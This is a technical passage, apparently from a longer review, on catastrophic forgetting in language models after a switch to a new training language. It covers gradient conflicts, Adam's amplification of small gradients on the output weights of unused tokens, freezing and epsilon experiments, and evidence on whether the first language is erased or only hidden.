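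Researchers usually compare the gradients from two languages by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found that gradients from two languages were less similar than gradients from the same language. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, tracked the cosines while fine-tuning two models with about 8 billion weights on the same material in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. In Llama 3, which began with weaker multilingual skills, the cosines varied widely and often fell below zero. In Qwen3 they stayed mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts tended to concentrate in particular layers, often the earliest or the last.

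Adjusting the updates to reduce conflicts between the languages' gradients raised average test scores in the eight languages by 1.6 to 2.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gain came from using batches with equal amounts of each language. Conflict between gradients therefore does some harm even when every language stays in training.

Such cosines are harder to interpret for an abrupt switch because they ignore the length of the gradients, and g₁ is short after long L1 training. The two gradients can therefore point in nearly opposite directions while the slope term adds little to the L1 loss. As the L1 loss rises, g₁ grows again, and a step along −g₁ would reduce that loss. But the batches contain no L1 text, so the update doesn't include g₁.

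### Which directions carry the damage

A random change to the weights would probably lie mostly in directions where L1 loss is nearly flat and so cause only mild forgetting, as Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Recent measurements suggest that much less of the change from training on new text lies in those directions.

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on English, then mathematics, then computer code, then German. They broke each weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. Before training, the strengths lie within a band predicted by random matrix theory. Training pushes some of them above it, and these strong directions hold much of what the network has learned. In at least 90 per cent of the hidden weight matrices, new text produced inputs and errors that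 favoured the strong directions before the model had trained on it. The weight changes that followed were also concentrated in those directions.

This helps explain the Greek case, which was a puzzle for Robert French's account. A new language can share almost no tokens with English and still activate directions the network learned from English, because no others respond as strongly. However, the only new language in Kallel and colleagues' training sequence was German, not Greek.

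Undoing the part of a later weight change that involved the strong directions, along with a few unusually weak ones, lowered loss on the earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons across GPT-2 and two other networks. Protecting the same directions during training cut forgetting by nearly half in an image classifier but only by about a tenth in GPT-2. GPT-2's output weights were also frozen after the first task, so the remaining forgetting must have come from the rest of the network. The results don't measure how much more forgetting there would have been if the output weights had kept changing.

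Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, looked at changes in a network's predictions instead of its weights. For a network that is linear in the weights being trained, they derived the shift in its old predictions before any training on the new task:

shift = −K₁₂ K₂₂⁻¹ r₂

Here r₂ is the list of errors on the new examples, K₁₂ contains the dot products between output gradients on old and new examples, and K₂₂ contains the same products among the new examples. The formula is exact when only a linear output layer is trained, using squared error, and approximate when the whole network is trained. In small image classifiers, between one and six patterns of change in the outputs accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the forgetting.

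Researchers penalised changes along ten patterns in a network's predictions for each task and left it free to change its predictions in every other way. On a sequence of five digit tasks, average forgetting fell from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy. Other changes in the network's predictions were as large as before, so these few patterns mattered most for forgetting.

A language model may have many vulnerable patterns, not just a few. According to Hidekel and Raviv, the number of vulnerable patterns is roughly the number of outputs times a factor they measured at between one and five. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would be at least 50,000 patterns. Their rule is only approximate for softmax outputs, and nobody has counted the patterns for a change of language.

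### Why the order matters

If the updates for two languages did not interact through curvature, training on English and then Russian would lead to the same weights as the reverse order. For one small step on each language, the difference between the two results is

weights(L1 then L2) − weights(L2 then L1) ≈ s² (H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two losses. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, tested the effect of order in a small GPT-2 model trained on equal parts of English and Russian. They raised the share of one language for 4,000 steps and then lowered it by the same amount for another 4,000, so that the total amount of each language didn't change. In general, the language with the larger share at the end came out better, and the other came out worse.

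The differences in loss were only 0.004 to 0.035 nats. Both languages stayed in training throughout, and the smaller share never fell below 5 per cent. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect from three of the four starting points, but it predicted the size poorly. Rukhovich and colleagues suspect that Adam, gradient noise and the length of the runs caused these errors.

### The shape of the curve

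The four-token model reproduces the quick rise in L1 loss that follows an abrupt switch. English loss rises fastest on the fifth French step, by 0.29 nats, and by only 0.15 on the tenth. Errors on French text drive the weight changes, and they are largest when the model still expects English. As the model learns French, the errors shrink, and so do the changes that harm English. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* likewise describes the first update as the difference between the new and the old next-token probabilities.

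The first steps on the second language raise the English loss less than the steps after them, because the model starts near a minimum of the English loss, where the curvature is low. In a real model this slow start might last only a few dozen or a few hundred steps, which is hard to see on a curve that covers 128,000 steps.

The English loss of the context-free toy model reaches about 5.2 after a hundred steps and keeps rising slowly, because nothing stops the English scores from falling. In real training, stray text in the first language helps stop the rise. If 1% of the tokens in the French training text were English, the toy model's English loss would settle at 5.3, and at 3% it would settle at 4.2. At these levels, the rare English examples, whose errors are now large, push the English scores up exactly as hard as the French examples push them down.

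A model that can recognise the language from context has no such fixed level, because the English examples can restore the language-specific weights without counteracting the French updates. With enough English examples, English loss can fall below its starting point, as it did in Gogoulou and colleagues' Danish models.

The L1 loss curve also flattens for other reasons. A declining learning rate, such as the one Arnett and colleagues used, makes later steps smaller. The model also keeps learning things from L2 text that help with L1, such as punctuation, numbers and names, which limits how bad its L1 predictions can get. Very long training may still worsen those predictions further as the model's internal representations slowly drift. Adam complicates the early part of the curve because it can turn a tiny but consistent gradient on a rarely used token's weights into a nearly full-size step.

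## The output weights of tokens the second language rarely uses

When an English-trained model switches to Korean, the output weights of its English tokens receive tiny gradients that nearly always push in the same direction. Adam turns these gradients into almost full-size steps. Han and colleagues stopped those steps in six models from four families. In five of the six, this removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean.

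### A push in one direction

Wherever a token is not the correct next token, the gradient on its output weights *w_t* is p_t × *h*, so training pushes them away from the hidden activations *h*. Training pulls them towards *h* only where the token is correct. During English training, the weights of a word like "because" get a strong pull each time it occurs and a weak push at every other position, and the two roughly balance. During Korean training, they get only the pushes. Of the 151,936 entries in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, 85,143 are never the correct next token in the 40 million tokens of Korean that Han and colleagues used.

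*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) described this push on rare words in a model trained from scratch on English. Blocking the pushes from positions where the correct token was not itself rare cut perplexity on rare words to about a tenth of its original value. Only weakening the pushes, according to how rare a token is, cut it from 439 to 75. Perplexity over all words stayed at 15.5, because rare words make up little of the text. After training switches to a second language, even common words of the first language become rare in the training text.

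### How Adam enlarges it

Suppose the model gives an English token a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in a Korean context, and the hidden activations are about 0.5 in size. The gradient on each of the token's output weights is then about 10⁻⁷. Plain gradient descent multiplies this by the learning rate, so the weight hardly moves. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, *m* of the gradient and *v* of its square:

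m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε)

Adam also corrects for both averages starting at zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, *m* and √*v* settle at the same size, so their ratio is close to 1 however small the gradient is. The constant ε keeps the division stable when √*v* is near zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, suggested 10⁻⁸ for ε and presented steps that do not depend on the gradient's scale as an advantage of the method.

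The table gives the size of one step as a fraction of the learning rate.

| Steady gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000001 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 output weights per token and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten Adam steps at the default ε lower the token's score by about 0.45 if the hidden activations keep the same signs. This cuts the token's probability by more than a third. Plain gradient descent would lower the score by 0.00005, even at a learning rate a thousand times higher.

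The same property helps a model learn rare words. With plain gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that this gap is smaller with Adam. An optimizer that responds strongly to a word's few appearances also responds strongly to the small gradients that lower the predicted probability of a word that never appears.

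Adam enlarges small gradients less when their sign keeps changing, because the positive and negative values cancel in *m* and the steps partly undo one another. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives the rule that movement grows in proportion to the number of steps when the sign is constant, and to the square root of that number when the sign fluctuates. Over 100 steps, a weight moves 100 step lengths in the first case and about 10 in the second.

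Han and colleagues checked how steady the gradients are by tracking weights across the whole network in three models for 120 steps. Weights with the smallest gradients moved mostly in one direction, ending up at a distance from their starting points equal to 67 to 90 per cent of the total distance they had travelled. For weights with the largest gradients, the figure was 25 to 43 per cent. A second measurement covered only the output weights. After Korean training, the weights of tokens that had never been the correct answer had moved 2.5 to 4 times as far as those of tokens that had been correct at least 1,000 times. A single shared direction accounted for 66 to 81 per cent of the squared movement for tokens that had never been correct, against 3 to 13 per cent for the others.

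### Freezing one group of weights at a time

Weights can move a long way without doing harm, so these distances don't show that the output weights cause the forgetting. To test whether they do, Han and colleagues repeated the Korean training with one group of weights held at its original values. If the model then forgot less, the movement of that group had contributed to the forgetting. They grouped the weights by gradient size, measured by √*v*, and by place: the output weights, the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token when the model reads it) and the body (all the layers in between).

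The models trained on 40 million tokens of Korean with no text from the earlier training mixed in, each at the learning rate that gave the best Korean performance. Forgetting is the average rise in loss on English and computer code. The table shows the percentage of forgetting that freezing each group prevented.

| Model | Output weights, small gradients | Input embeddings, small gradients | Body, small gradients | Body, same number of weights as the output group |
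|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 31.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 33.7 | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 37.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 31.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 51.0 | shared with output | 0.2 | 12.3 |

Freezing the output group did not harm the learning of Korean in any of the five. The first comparison alone could merely reflect the number of frozen weights, because 74 to 86 per cent of the output weights have small gradients, compared with about 1 per cent of the body weights. The last column is included for this reason.

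The input embeddings are a useful control because they also store one list of numbers per token, but an input embedding receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. In the models with separate input and output tables, 35 to 51 per cent of the input weights received no gradient during Korean training, while every output weight received one.

The body weights also contribute to forgetting. Freezing those with larger gradients removed 26 to 57 per cent of the forgetting in the same five models. In four of them it also reduced Korean learning by 14 to 41 per cent, because training those weights improved the models' Korean while eroding their English. In OLMo the reduction was only 1 per cent. Freezing one group of weights affects the others, so these shares can add up to more than 100 per cent and don't show how much of the forgetting happens in each place. The experiment does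 show that about a third to a half of the forgetting can be prevented at the output without reducing Korean learning, which is rarely possible in the body.

### Counting tokens before training

If the damage is to tokens that the new text doesn't use, token counts should help predict it. One such measure is vocabulary deficiency, the share of positions in the old-language test text whose correct token is rare in the new text. The table compares it with the forgetting, measured in nats.

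| Model | New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | mathematics | 34% | 0.04 |
| | computer code | 56% | 0.08 |
| | Korean | 63% | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | mathematics | 34% | 0.06 |
| | computer code | 56% | 0.08 |
| | Korean | 63% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | mathematics | 51% | 0.03 |
| | computer code | 53% | 0.18 |
| | Korean | 61% | 0.63 |

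Within each model the order is right, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the learning rate. Each combination of model and training text ran at its own best rate, which for Korean was more than three times the rate for code. When Han and colleagues trained the 410-million-weight Pythia on code at the Korean rate, it forgot 0.32 nats instead of 0.08. At that shared rate, Korean caused about twice as much forgetting as code, compared with eight times as much when each ran at its own best rate. The test texts also differ slightly from row to row, because each leaves out the kind of text the model was learning.

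Another comparison used the same type of training in two languages. Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers in English, and KoAlpaca is its Korean counterpart. Slowing updates to the output weights removed 6 to 15 per cent of the forgetting caused by Alpaca and 30 to 43 per cent of that caused by KoAlpaca. The output weights account for more of the forgetting when the new text brings a new vocabulary, whether the training uses raw text or instructions.

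Deficiency doesn't reliably predict how much a particular model will forget. Across ten combinations of model and text, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Correcting for how well each model already predicted the new text did not help.

They also tried only Korean as a second language, so the ranking of one language against another is untested. Danish and Norwegian are likely to be a problem for that ranking. They share nearly all their tokens, yet in Gogoulou and colleagues' experiments, training on either one damaged the model's performance on the other.

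### Raising epsilon on the output layer

Based on the ε column in the step-size table, one possible remedy is to set ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output weights and keep it at 10⁻⁸ everywhere else. The weights of unused tokens would then almost stop moving, because their √*v* is typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which leaves them less than a thousandth of their normal step. Tokens that Korean uses heavily have larger gradients and could still learn. This doesn't require listing the unused tokens in advance.

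Han and colleagues tried this on eight models with up to 12 billion weights. In seven of them it removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting, and on average the models learned Korean no worse. Qwen2.5's forgetting fell from 0.63 to 0.20 nats and OLMo-2's from 1.14 to 0.69. Two methods that act on the weights more directly gave almost the same result. One froze the weights of every token that occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean text, and the other updated a token's weights only on steps where the token appears. On Qwen2.5 the three methods removed 69.5, 70.7 and 70.2 per cent of the forgetting at the same learning rate. That agreement is good evidence that the benefit comes from holding the rarely used tokens' weights still, and that ε is only a convenient way to do so.

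A low-rank adapter is a small set of new weights trained alongside a frozen model, and it normally leaves the output weights unchanged. TinyLlama with an adapter forgot 0.06 nats. Training the output weights as well increased this to 1.02 nats, and raising ε on them brought it back to 0.08. Adapters train at about ten times the usual learning rate, which exaggerates the effect. At that same high rate, TinyLlama without an adapter forgot 5.1 nats even with its output weights frozen, so changes to the body alone can cause severe forgetting if the steps are large enough.

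The largest models forgot only about 0.1 nats, but they had trained on very little Korean for their size. When Han and colleagues continued the runs from 40 to 160 million tokens, the 12-billion-weight model's forgetting rose from 0.04 to 0.08 nats (at a lower learning rate than in the main experiment). The share of forgetting that the higher ε removed also rose, from 76 to 84 per cent.

### Repairs made after training

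If the output weights of unused tokens have all drifted in one shared direction, it should be possible to subtract that drift when training ends. Han and colleagues tried this on three models. Removing a quarter to a half of the shared drift worked best and reversed between 0.7 and 4.6 per cent of the forgetting. Removing all of it left the forgetting about the same and undid 8 to 134 per cent of the Korean learning. The 134 per cent was for OLMo-2, which ended up worse at Korean than before its Korean training.

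They then kept the shared drift and removed the rest of the movement instead. Forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, while the learning of Korean hardly changed. They concluded that the rest of the movement contains adjustments that partly protect English from the shared drift, which pushes its tokens down. Subtracting the drift afterwards leaves those adjustments in place when there is no longer any drift to offset.

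That explanation fits the results but is incomplete. It doesn't account for where all the compensation occurs, and a test for compensation in the body of the network was inconclusive. In a run that had kept 1 per cent of older text, fully restoring the original output weights of unused tokens made forgetting worse at each of six points during training, by 12 per cent at the first and 69 per cent at the last. Moving every weight in the network part of the way back does recover English, but it worsens Korean.

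### What the output weights don't explain

Between a third and three fifths of the forgetting remains in the seven stable models even with the higher ε. Kallel and colleagues' GPT-2 also kept forgetting with its output weights frozen.

Raising ε worked less reliably on the smallest model, a Pythia with 160 million weights. At the learning rate where it learned the most Korean, the model forgot 3.1 nats, and raising ε increased the forgetting by 22 per cent. At a tenth of that rate it forgot 1.4 nats, and raising ε reduced the forgetting by 73 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the first result as a collapse of the whole network, which no change to the output layer can prevent. This matters for experiments that train small bilingual models from scratch, because those models are about the same size.

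The 410-million-weight model was also unreliable because the benefit of the higher ε varied tenfold with the random seed. The runs that kept the least English tended to learn the least Korean too, so some of them seem to have trained poorly overall.

Attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, may separately contribute to the forgetting. In the KoAlpaca experiment, freezing them removed 43 per cent of the forgetting in the 410-million-weight Pythia and 30 per cent in the larger one, while barely reducing learning. In the smaller model, this removed more forgetting than the higher ε did. Han and colleagues leave open whether the attention layers contribute separately, because freezing so many weights also changes the hidden activations that reach the output.

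Another proposal is to freeze the layers nearest the input. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), this substantially reduced forgetting over a sequence of tasks, though less than replaying old data did. But when Qwen2.5 was trained on Korean, freezing its lowest six layers made forgetting slightly worse and reduced learning by 11 per cent. The two results needn't conflict, since where forgetting happens seems to depend on how new the vocabulary is.

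Adam is not necessary for catastrophic forgetting either, since McCloskey and Cohen found it in networks trained by ordinary backpropagation. But Adam may well make forgetting worse. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) reports that plain gradient descent often forgot less than Adam on a range of standard test problems, though it also warns that changing the measure of forgetting could reverse such conclusions. This explanation does not apply to optimizers that, like the newer Muon, do not rescale each weight separately.

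Stopping training from pushing down the scores of unused tokens doesn't protect the rest of the network either. The artificial-grammar experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* used a loss that ignored any token whose score was already far below the highest. The suppressed rules stopped losing probability, but the slow change in the model's internal representations continued as before.

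No other group seems to have repeated the freezing experiments. The closest independent test is older and concerns speech. *CL-MASR* (2023), a benchmark for adding languages to speech recognition models, attributed the heavy forgetting in OpenAI's Whisper to its use of one set of 51,865 tokens for all languages. Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024), in *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, then taught Whisper Esperanto while freezing the weights of tokens that Esperanto doesn't use. The English word error rate fell from 15.46 to 14.96 per cent.

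The freeze lowered the error rate by half a point, which was over half of the remaining damage, since the original model's error rate was 14.57 per cent. Little damage remained because other protections, including some replayed English, were already in place. Ordinary training on Esperanto had raised the English error rate to 69 per cent, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that increase the freeze alone would have prevented. Esperanto is also a mild test because it shares its alphabet with English.

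After an abrupt switch, pretraining continues for much longer than most of these experiments do. Arnett and colleagues trained on about a billion tokens of the second language, 25 times the usual amount in these experiments. Han and colleagues' longest Korean run reached 400 million tokens, and by then a higher ε on the output layer removed 85 per cent of the forgetting, up from 75 per cent at 20 million. But that run mixed in 1 per cent of older text throughout, so the English tokens never went unused.

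## Whether the first language is erased or only hidden

A model's L1 loss can rise because the network still processes L1 text well but gives L1 tokens too little probability, or because its layers no longer turn L1 text into useful hidden activations. In the first case the language is hidden and should return after a little L1 training, while in the second the model has to learn it again. The drift of the output weights is damage of the first kind, but Han and colleagues recovered less than 5 per cent of the forgetting by undoing this drift after training.

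Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trace the distinction between erased and hidden knowledge to psychologists of the 1960s, who separated what a person has stored in memory from what that person can retrieve. Researchers have since recovered apparently lost abilities in neural networks by changing the prompt, using a few old training examples, or reading the abilities out of the hidden activations. So a network can retain knowledge that its output doesn't show. How long that knowledge lasts was less clear, and most of this work concerned separate tasks or facts rather than a whole language.

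### An artificial language with deleted rules

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* measures the duration in an artificial grammar whose rules the researchers know completely. Each sequence starts as one symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair, and the 16 symbols that result are the tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main version each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs. The six pairs behave like synonyms, because no two symbols share a pair and so any of the six identifies the symbol it came from.

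The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This change removed rules without adding any, much as French disappears from the data when a bilingual model's training moves to English alone.

At first, half of the rules in the sequences the model generated were deleted ones. That share fell to nearly zero, first for the rules that produce tokens directly and last for the rule at the top. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. The researchers explain the order by the size of the first update, which is proportional to the difference between the old and new next-token probabilities. Deleting a rule high in the hierarchy changes those probabilities less, so the first update is smaller. This argument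 covers only the lowest level, and the researchers leave the full explanation as an open problem.

The hidden activations changed much later. The researchers replaced a kept pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the activations for the two versions, which are nearly the same if the model still treats the pairs as synonyms. They stayed nearly the same for orders of magnitude more steps after the model had stopped generating the deleted rules. Throughout that period, the model could also predict the continuation almost optimally when given a context written partly with deleted rules. Eventually the activations for the synonyms moved apart, towards the values for two unrelated symbols, and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

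### Why the learning rate matters twice

The two stages respond differently to the learning rate η:

steps until the outputs change ∝ 1/η

steps until the representations change ∝ 1/η²

Both follow from the rule that, under Adam, the distance a weight moves grows in proportion to the number of steps when the gradient is steady, and to the square root of that number when it is random. Each step is about the size of the learning rate η, so covering a distance D takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore triples the number of steps needed with a steady gradient and multiplies it by nine with a random one.

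The researchers ran the grammar experiment at three learning rates, η, spanning a factor of ten. The curves for generated rules lined up when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by η, and the curves for the representations lined up when they multiplied it by η². They concluded that a steady push suppresses the unused rules, while the representations decay because random noise in the updates slowly moves the weights away from their pretrained values. Two further tests supported this. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, made the second stage start earlier when it was strong enough. A pull back towards the pretrained weights delayed the second stage or prevented it. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped generating the deleted rules.

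This is good evidence for the case where a grammar only shrinks. A second language also brings new rules, and the steady push may then damage old representations directly. In a smaller experiment, the team replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model fell back to predicting from the levels below the change and had to relearn everything from that level up. When the new rules were at the bottom, the level that produces the tokens, its loss on the new grammar rose to roughly that of random guessing, and recovery took longest. An abrupt switch from English to Greek, which replaces nearly all the tokens, may resemble this case more than the deletion of synonyms. The experiment did not establish how much of the old grammar survived.

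### Dropping French from a bilingual model

For natural language, the same researchers trained a model with 34 million weights on English and French for 100,000 steps, or 3.3 billion tokens. To make the training data, they machine-translated every sentence in a set of web documents, then rebuilt each document with each sentence randomly in one of the two languages. They then trained the model for another 100,000 steps on English documents alone, at a constant learning rate.

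The model almost stopped generating French well before step 100. Until about step 100, it still used French context to predict the next French sentence as well as it used English context to predict the next English one, and its hidden states could still be used to tell real French sentences from shuffled ones. Both abilities then declined. By the end of training, informative French context helped it hardly more than it helped a model never trained on French.

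The relearning results were consistent with this. The researchers restarted bilingual training from the checkpoints at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. From step 100, French loss returned almost at once to the level of the original bilingual model. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning French took nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English to learn it. Both were faster than a model learning French from random weights. The advantage from earlier French training had therefore nearly disappeared after about 33 million tokens of English.

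The pattern was similar when the researchers dropped English and kept French, used English and Turkish, or turned off weight decay, though they ran each of these continuations only once. They also fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on programs in a single formatting style, and found the two stages only in some cases.

These models learned both languages together, and the languages alternated within documents, so the models were trained to use French sentences to predict English ones. After an abrupt switch, a model has had no such training and must learn L2 almost from nothing, which requires large, consistent changes in the layers between input and output. Han and colleagues found that freezing many of the weights in those layers protected English but slowed the learning of Korean. A language learned alone may therefore become hard to recover sooner than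 French did here.

The learning-rate test is also missing for natural language. The evidence for random drift in the bilingual model is a slight change, at around step 100, in how fast the weights moved away from their starting point. The two stages were also much closer together than in the grammar. The model lost the ability to write French before step 100 and most of its advantage in relearning French by step 1,000.

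### Facts that disappear and return

Palit and colleagues found that training a model only on new facts can first hide old facts and then bring them back. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of 4,000 people, with six facts about each, such as birthplace and employer. For each kind of fact, they drew the answers for the 2,000 people in group A from one half of the possible answers, and those for the 2,000 in group B from the other half. Once the model knew every fact, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

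Recall of the facts about group A collapsed to 12 per cent within a few dozen steps. It then partly recovered, although none of those facts appeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half for 86 per cent of the old facts. It had kept these facts, but answers from the other half now outranked the correct ones.

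A two-layer network reproduced the whole sequence and allowed the team to work out why it happens. Questions about different people's birthplaces share most of their wording, so the network's inputs for them overlap. An update that corrects the answer for one new person therefore shifts the hidden activations for all these questions, old and new. Because all the new answers lie in the same half of the vocabulary, updates early in training shift the activations together in a direction that favours that half.

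Normalization makes this worse at first and later reverses it. A transformer rescales the activations to a fixed length before the output layer. Suppose the part of the activations that identifies one fact has length 1, and a shared shift at right angles to it grows from 0 to 3. The total length is then about 3.2, and after rescaling to length 1 the identifying part has shrunk to 0.32. While the model still has the new people's answers wrong, shrinking those parts lowers its loss. Once it has learned them, the shift drowns out correct answers, so gradient descent reduces it again. The team's equation for the size of the shift, *s*, comes down to this:

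rate of change of *s* ∝ σ × γ_shared − *s* × γ_individual

Here σ is the size of the identifying part. γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the identifying parts. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Later γ_individual turns positive while γ_shared stays near zero, and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the second term disappears and the collapse is permanent.

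The activations for each old fact also drift individually. Nothing reverses this drift, and it causes the slow decline at the end. When the team subtracted the average change in the transformer's scores for each kind of fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then tracked 422 facts that OLMo 2, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, already answered correctly. When the model trained on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, its accuracy on the old facts collapsed and then recovered. Accuracy also collapsed when it trained on real products and their manufacturers, but did not recover even after the model had learned every new fact. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update in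 the transformer's layers restored most of the old facts in both cases.

### Would a change of language produce the same collapse?

The collapse and recovery occur only when the model has a normalization layer, the inputs share structure, and the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. Every transformer has a normalization layer.

Whether a language switch meets the condition on answers depends on the two languages. Korean and Greek text use mostly different tokens from English text, so nearly all the new answers lie outside the English part of the vocabulary. Danish and Norwegian share nearly all their tokens, so a general shift towards new tokens can't explain why training on either one damages the other.

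The condition on inputs is the hardest to judge. Questions about two people's birthplaces differ only in the name, while an English and a Korean sentence may share no tokens. But Kallel and colleagues found that new text mostly activates directions a network has already learned, which would let a shift from L2 training spread to L1. Training only on L1 also doesn't teach a model to keep two languages apart. The condition probably holds to some degree early in L2 training, and less as the model learns to distinguish the languages.

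Recovery also requires the new material to become arbitrary, with no shared patterns left to exploit. L2 text doesn't, because it is full of regularities, such as common words and word endings, that let a model predict the next token from the general kind of context. It resembles the products more than the invented people. The theory therefore predicts a collapse that doesn't reverse, and L1 loss did stay high for 64,000 steps after the abrupt switches in Arnett and colleagues' experiment.

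However, a shift that never reverses would produce the same loss curve as real erasure. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the strongest direction from each weight update after a language switch and see how much L1 comes back. No one seems to have tried this. The failed repair by Han and colleagues was a different test, because they subtracted drift only from the output weights, whereas Palit and colleagues edited the layers below.

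The opposite edit can also restore old abilities. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, kept the strong directions of each weight update and deleted the many weak ones that looked like random noise. They tested this on two models, each fine-tuned on seven narrow tasks. On the benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores, the edit reversed 81 per cent of the damage on average, and the models kept 97 per cent of their accuracy on the new tasks. Both edits could work if forgetting has two sources, a shared shift in the strong directions and accumulated noise in the weak ones. But a model learns far more from a billion tokens of a new language than from a narrow task, and some of that knowledge may sit in directions the method would delete.

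### Traces after an abrupt switch

In the most direct relearning test after an abrupt switch, Plantinga and colleagues retrained a speech recognition model on German after it had lost the language during French training. It reached 70 per cent accuracy at predicting the next token in 14 per cent fewer steps than models trained only on French, and 13 per cent fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German in particular, not just any first language.

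The trace was mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. In these layers, the model's activations for German recordings stayed slightly closer than a French-only model's to those of a German-only model, and this difference had stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates. The advantage in relearning shrank most when the researchers swapped these layers with those of a French-only model. Longer German training did not keep strengthening the trace, and in most of the language pairs it peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates of first-language training and then weakened slightly.

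A saving of 14 per cent is real but small, and it may not carry over to text. The lowest layers of a speech model process sound features that German and French share, whereas the lowest layer of a text model stores tokens, and two languages in different scripts share almost none. The speech test was harsher in one respect, because each language had its own tokenizer, so the old output weights were assigned to new tokens after the switch.

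For text, the best evidence after an abrupt switch is structural priming. Arnett and colleagues take two constructions with the same meaning, such as "shows a hat to the boxer" (A) and "shows the boxer a hat" (B), and calculate how strongly the model prefers A in L2 after an L1 sentence of each type:

preference for A = P(A | prime) / (P(A | prime) + P(B | prime))

If a model's preference for construction A in an L2 sentence is 0.55 after an L1 sentence that uses A and 0.50 after one that uses B, the L1 sentence has primed its own construction. At the end of L2 training, every abrupt-switch model that paired English with Dutch or Spanish still showed this priming from L1 to L2, as did the model that went from English to Polish. The models that paired English with Greek did not. The effects were weaker than in models whose second stage mixed the languages.

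The priming appeared while the models were learning L2 and losing L1, so they were probably using grammar learned from L1 to process L2. L2 text would then keep training that grammar and protect it, which also fits the weaker results for less similar languages. Part of the effect might not depend on L1 training, since English and Spanish passives have the same word order and a model trained only on Spanish might respond to that similarity. A fair test would therefore compare these models with one trained only on L2.

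Benymon and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 7 million weights on English for 70 steps, then on German for 170 steps or Finnish for 138. They used cosine similarity to compare the model's activations for 20 English sentences before and after the second-language training. The similarity was still between 0.76 and 0.86 in the two transformer layers, but in the input embeddings it had fallen to −0.13 after German and −0.11 after Finnish.

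The study doesn't establish that English survives in the middle of the network and disappears at its edge. The model had trained on English for only 70 steps, so it had little English to lose. The researchers ran each condition once and did not measure loss. The transformer layers' activations for German and Finnish sentences also moved closer to their original values during L2 training, so high similarity may reflect some general change in the network. The output weights could plausibly explain the embedding result. The model uses one table both to read tokens and to score them, so training that steadily lowers the scores of unused English tokens would change their embeddings too. The embeddings for German and Finnish sentences, whose tokens were in use, kept similarities of 0.67 and 0.51.

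### How long the first language stays recoverable

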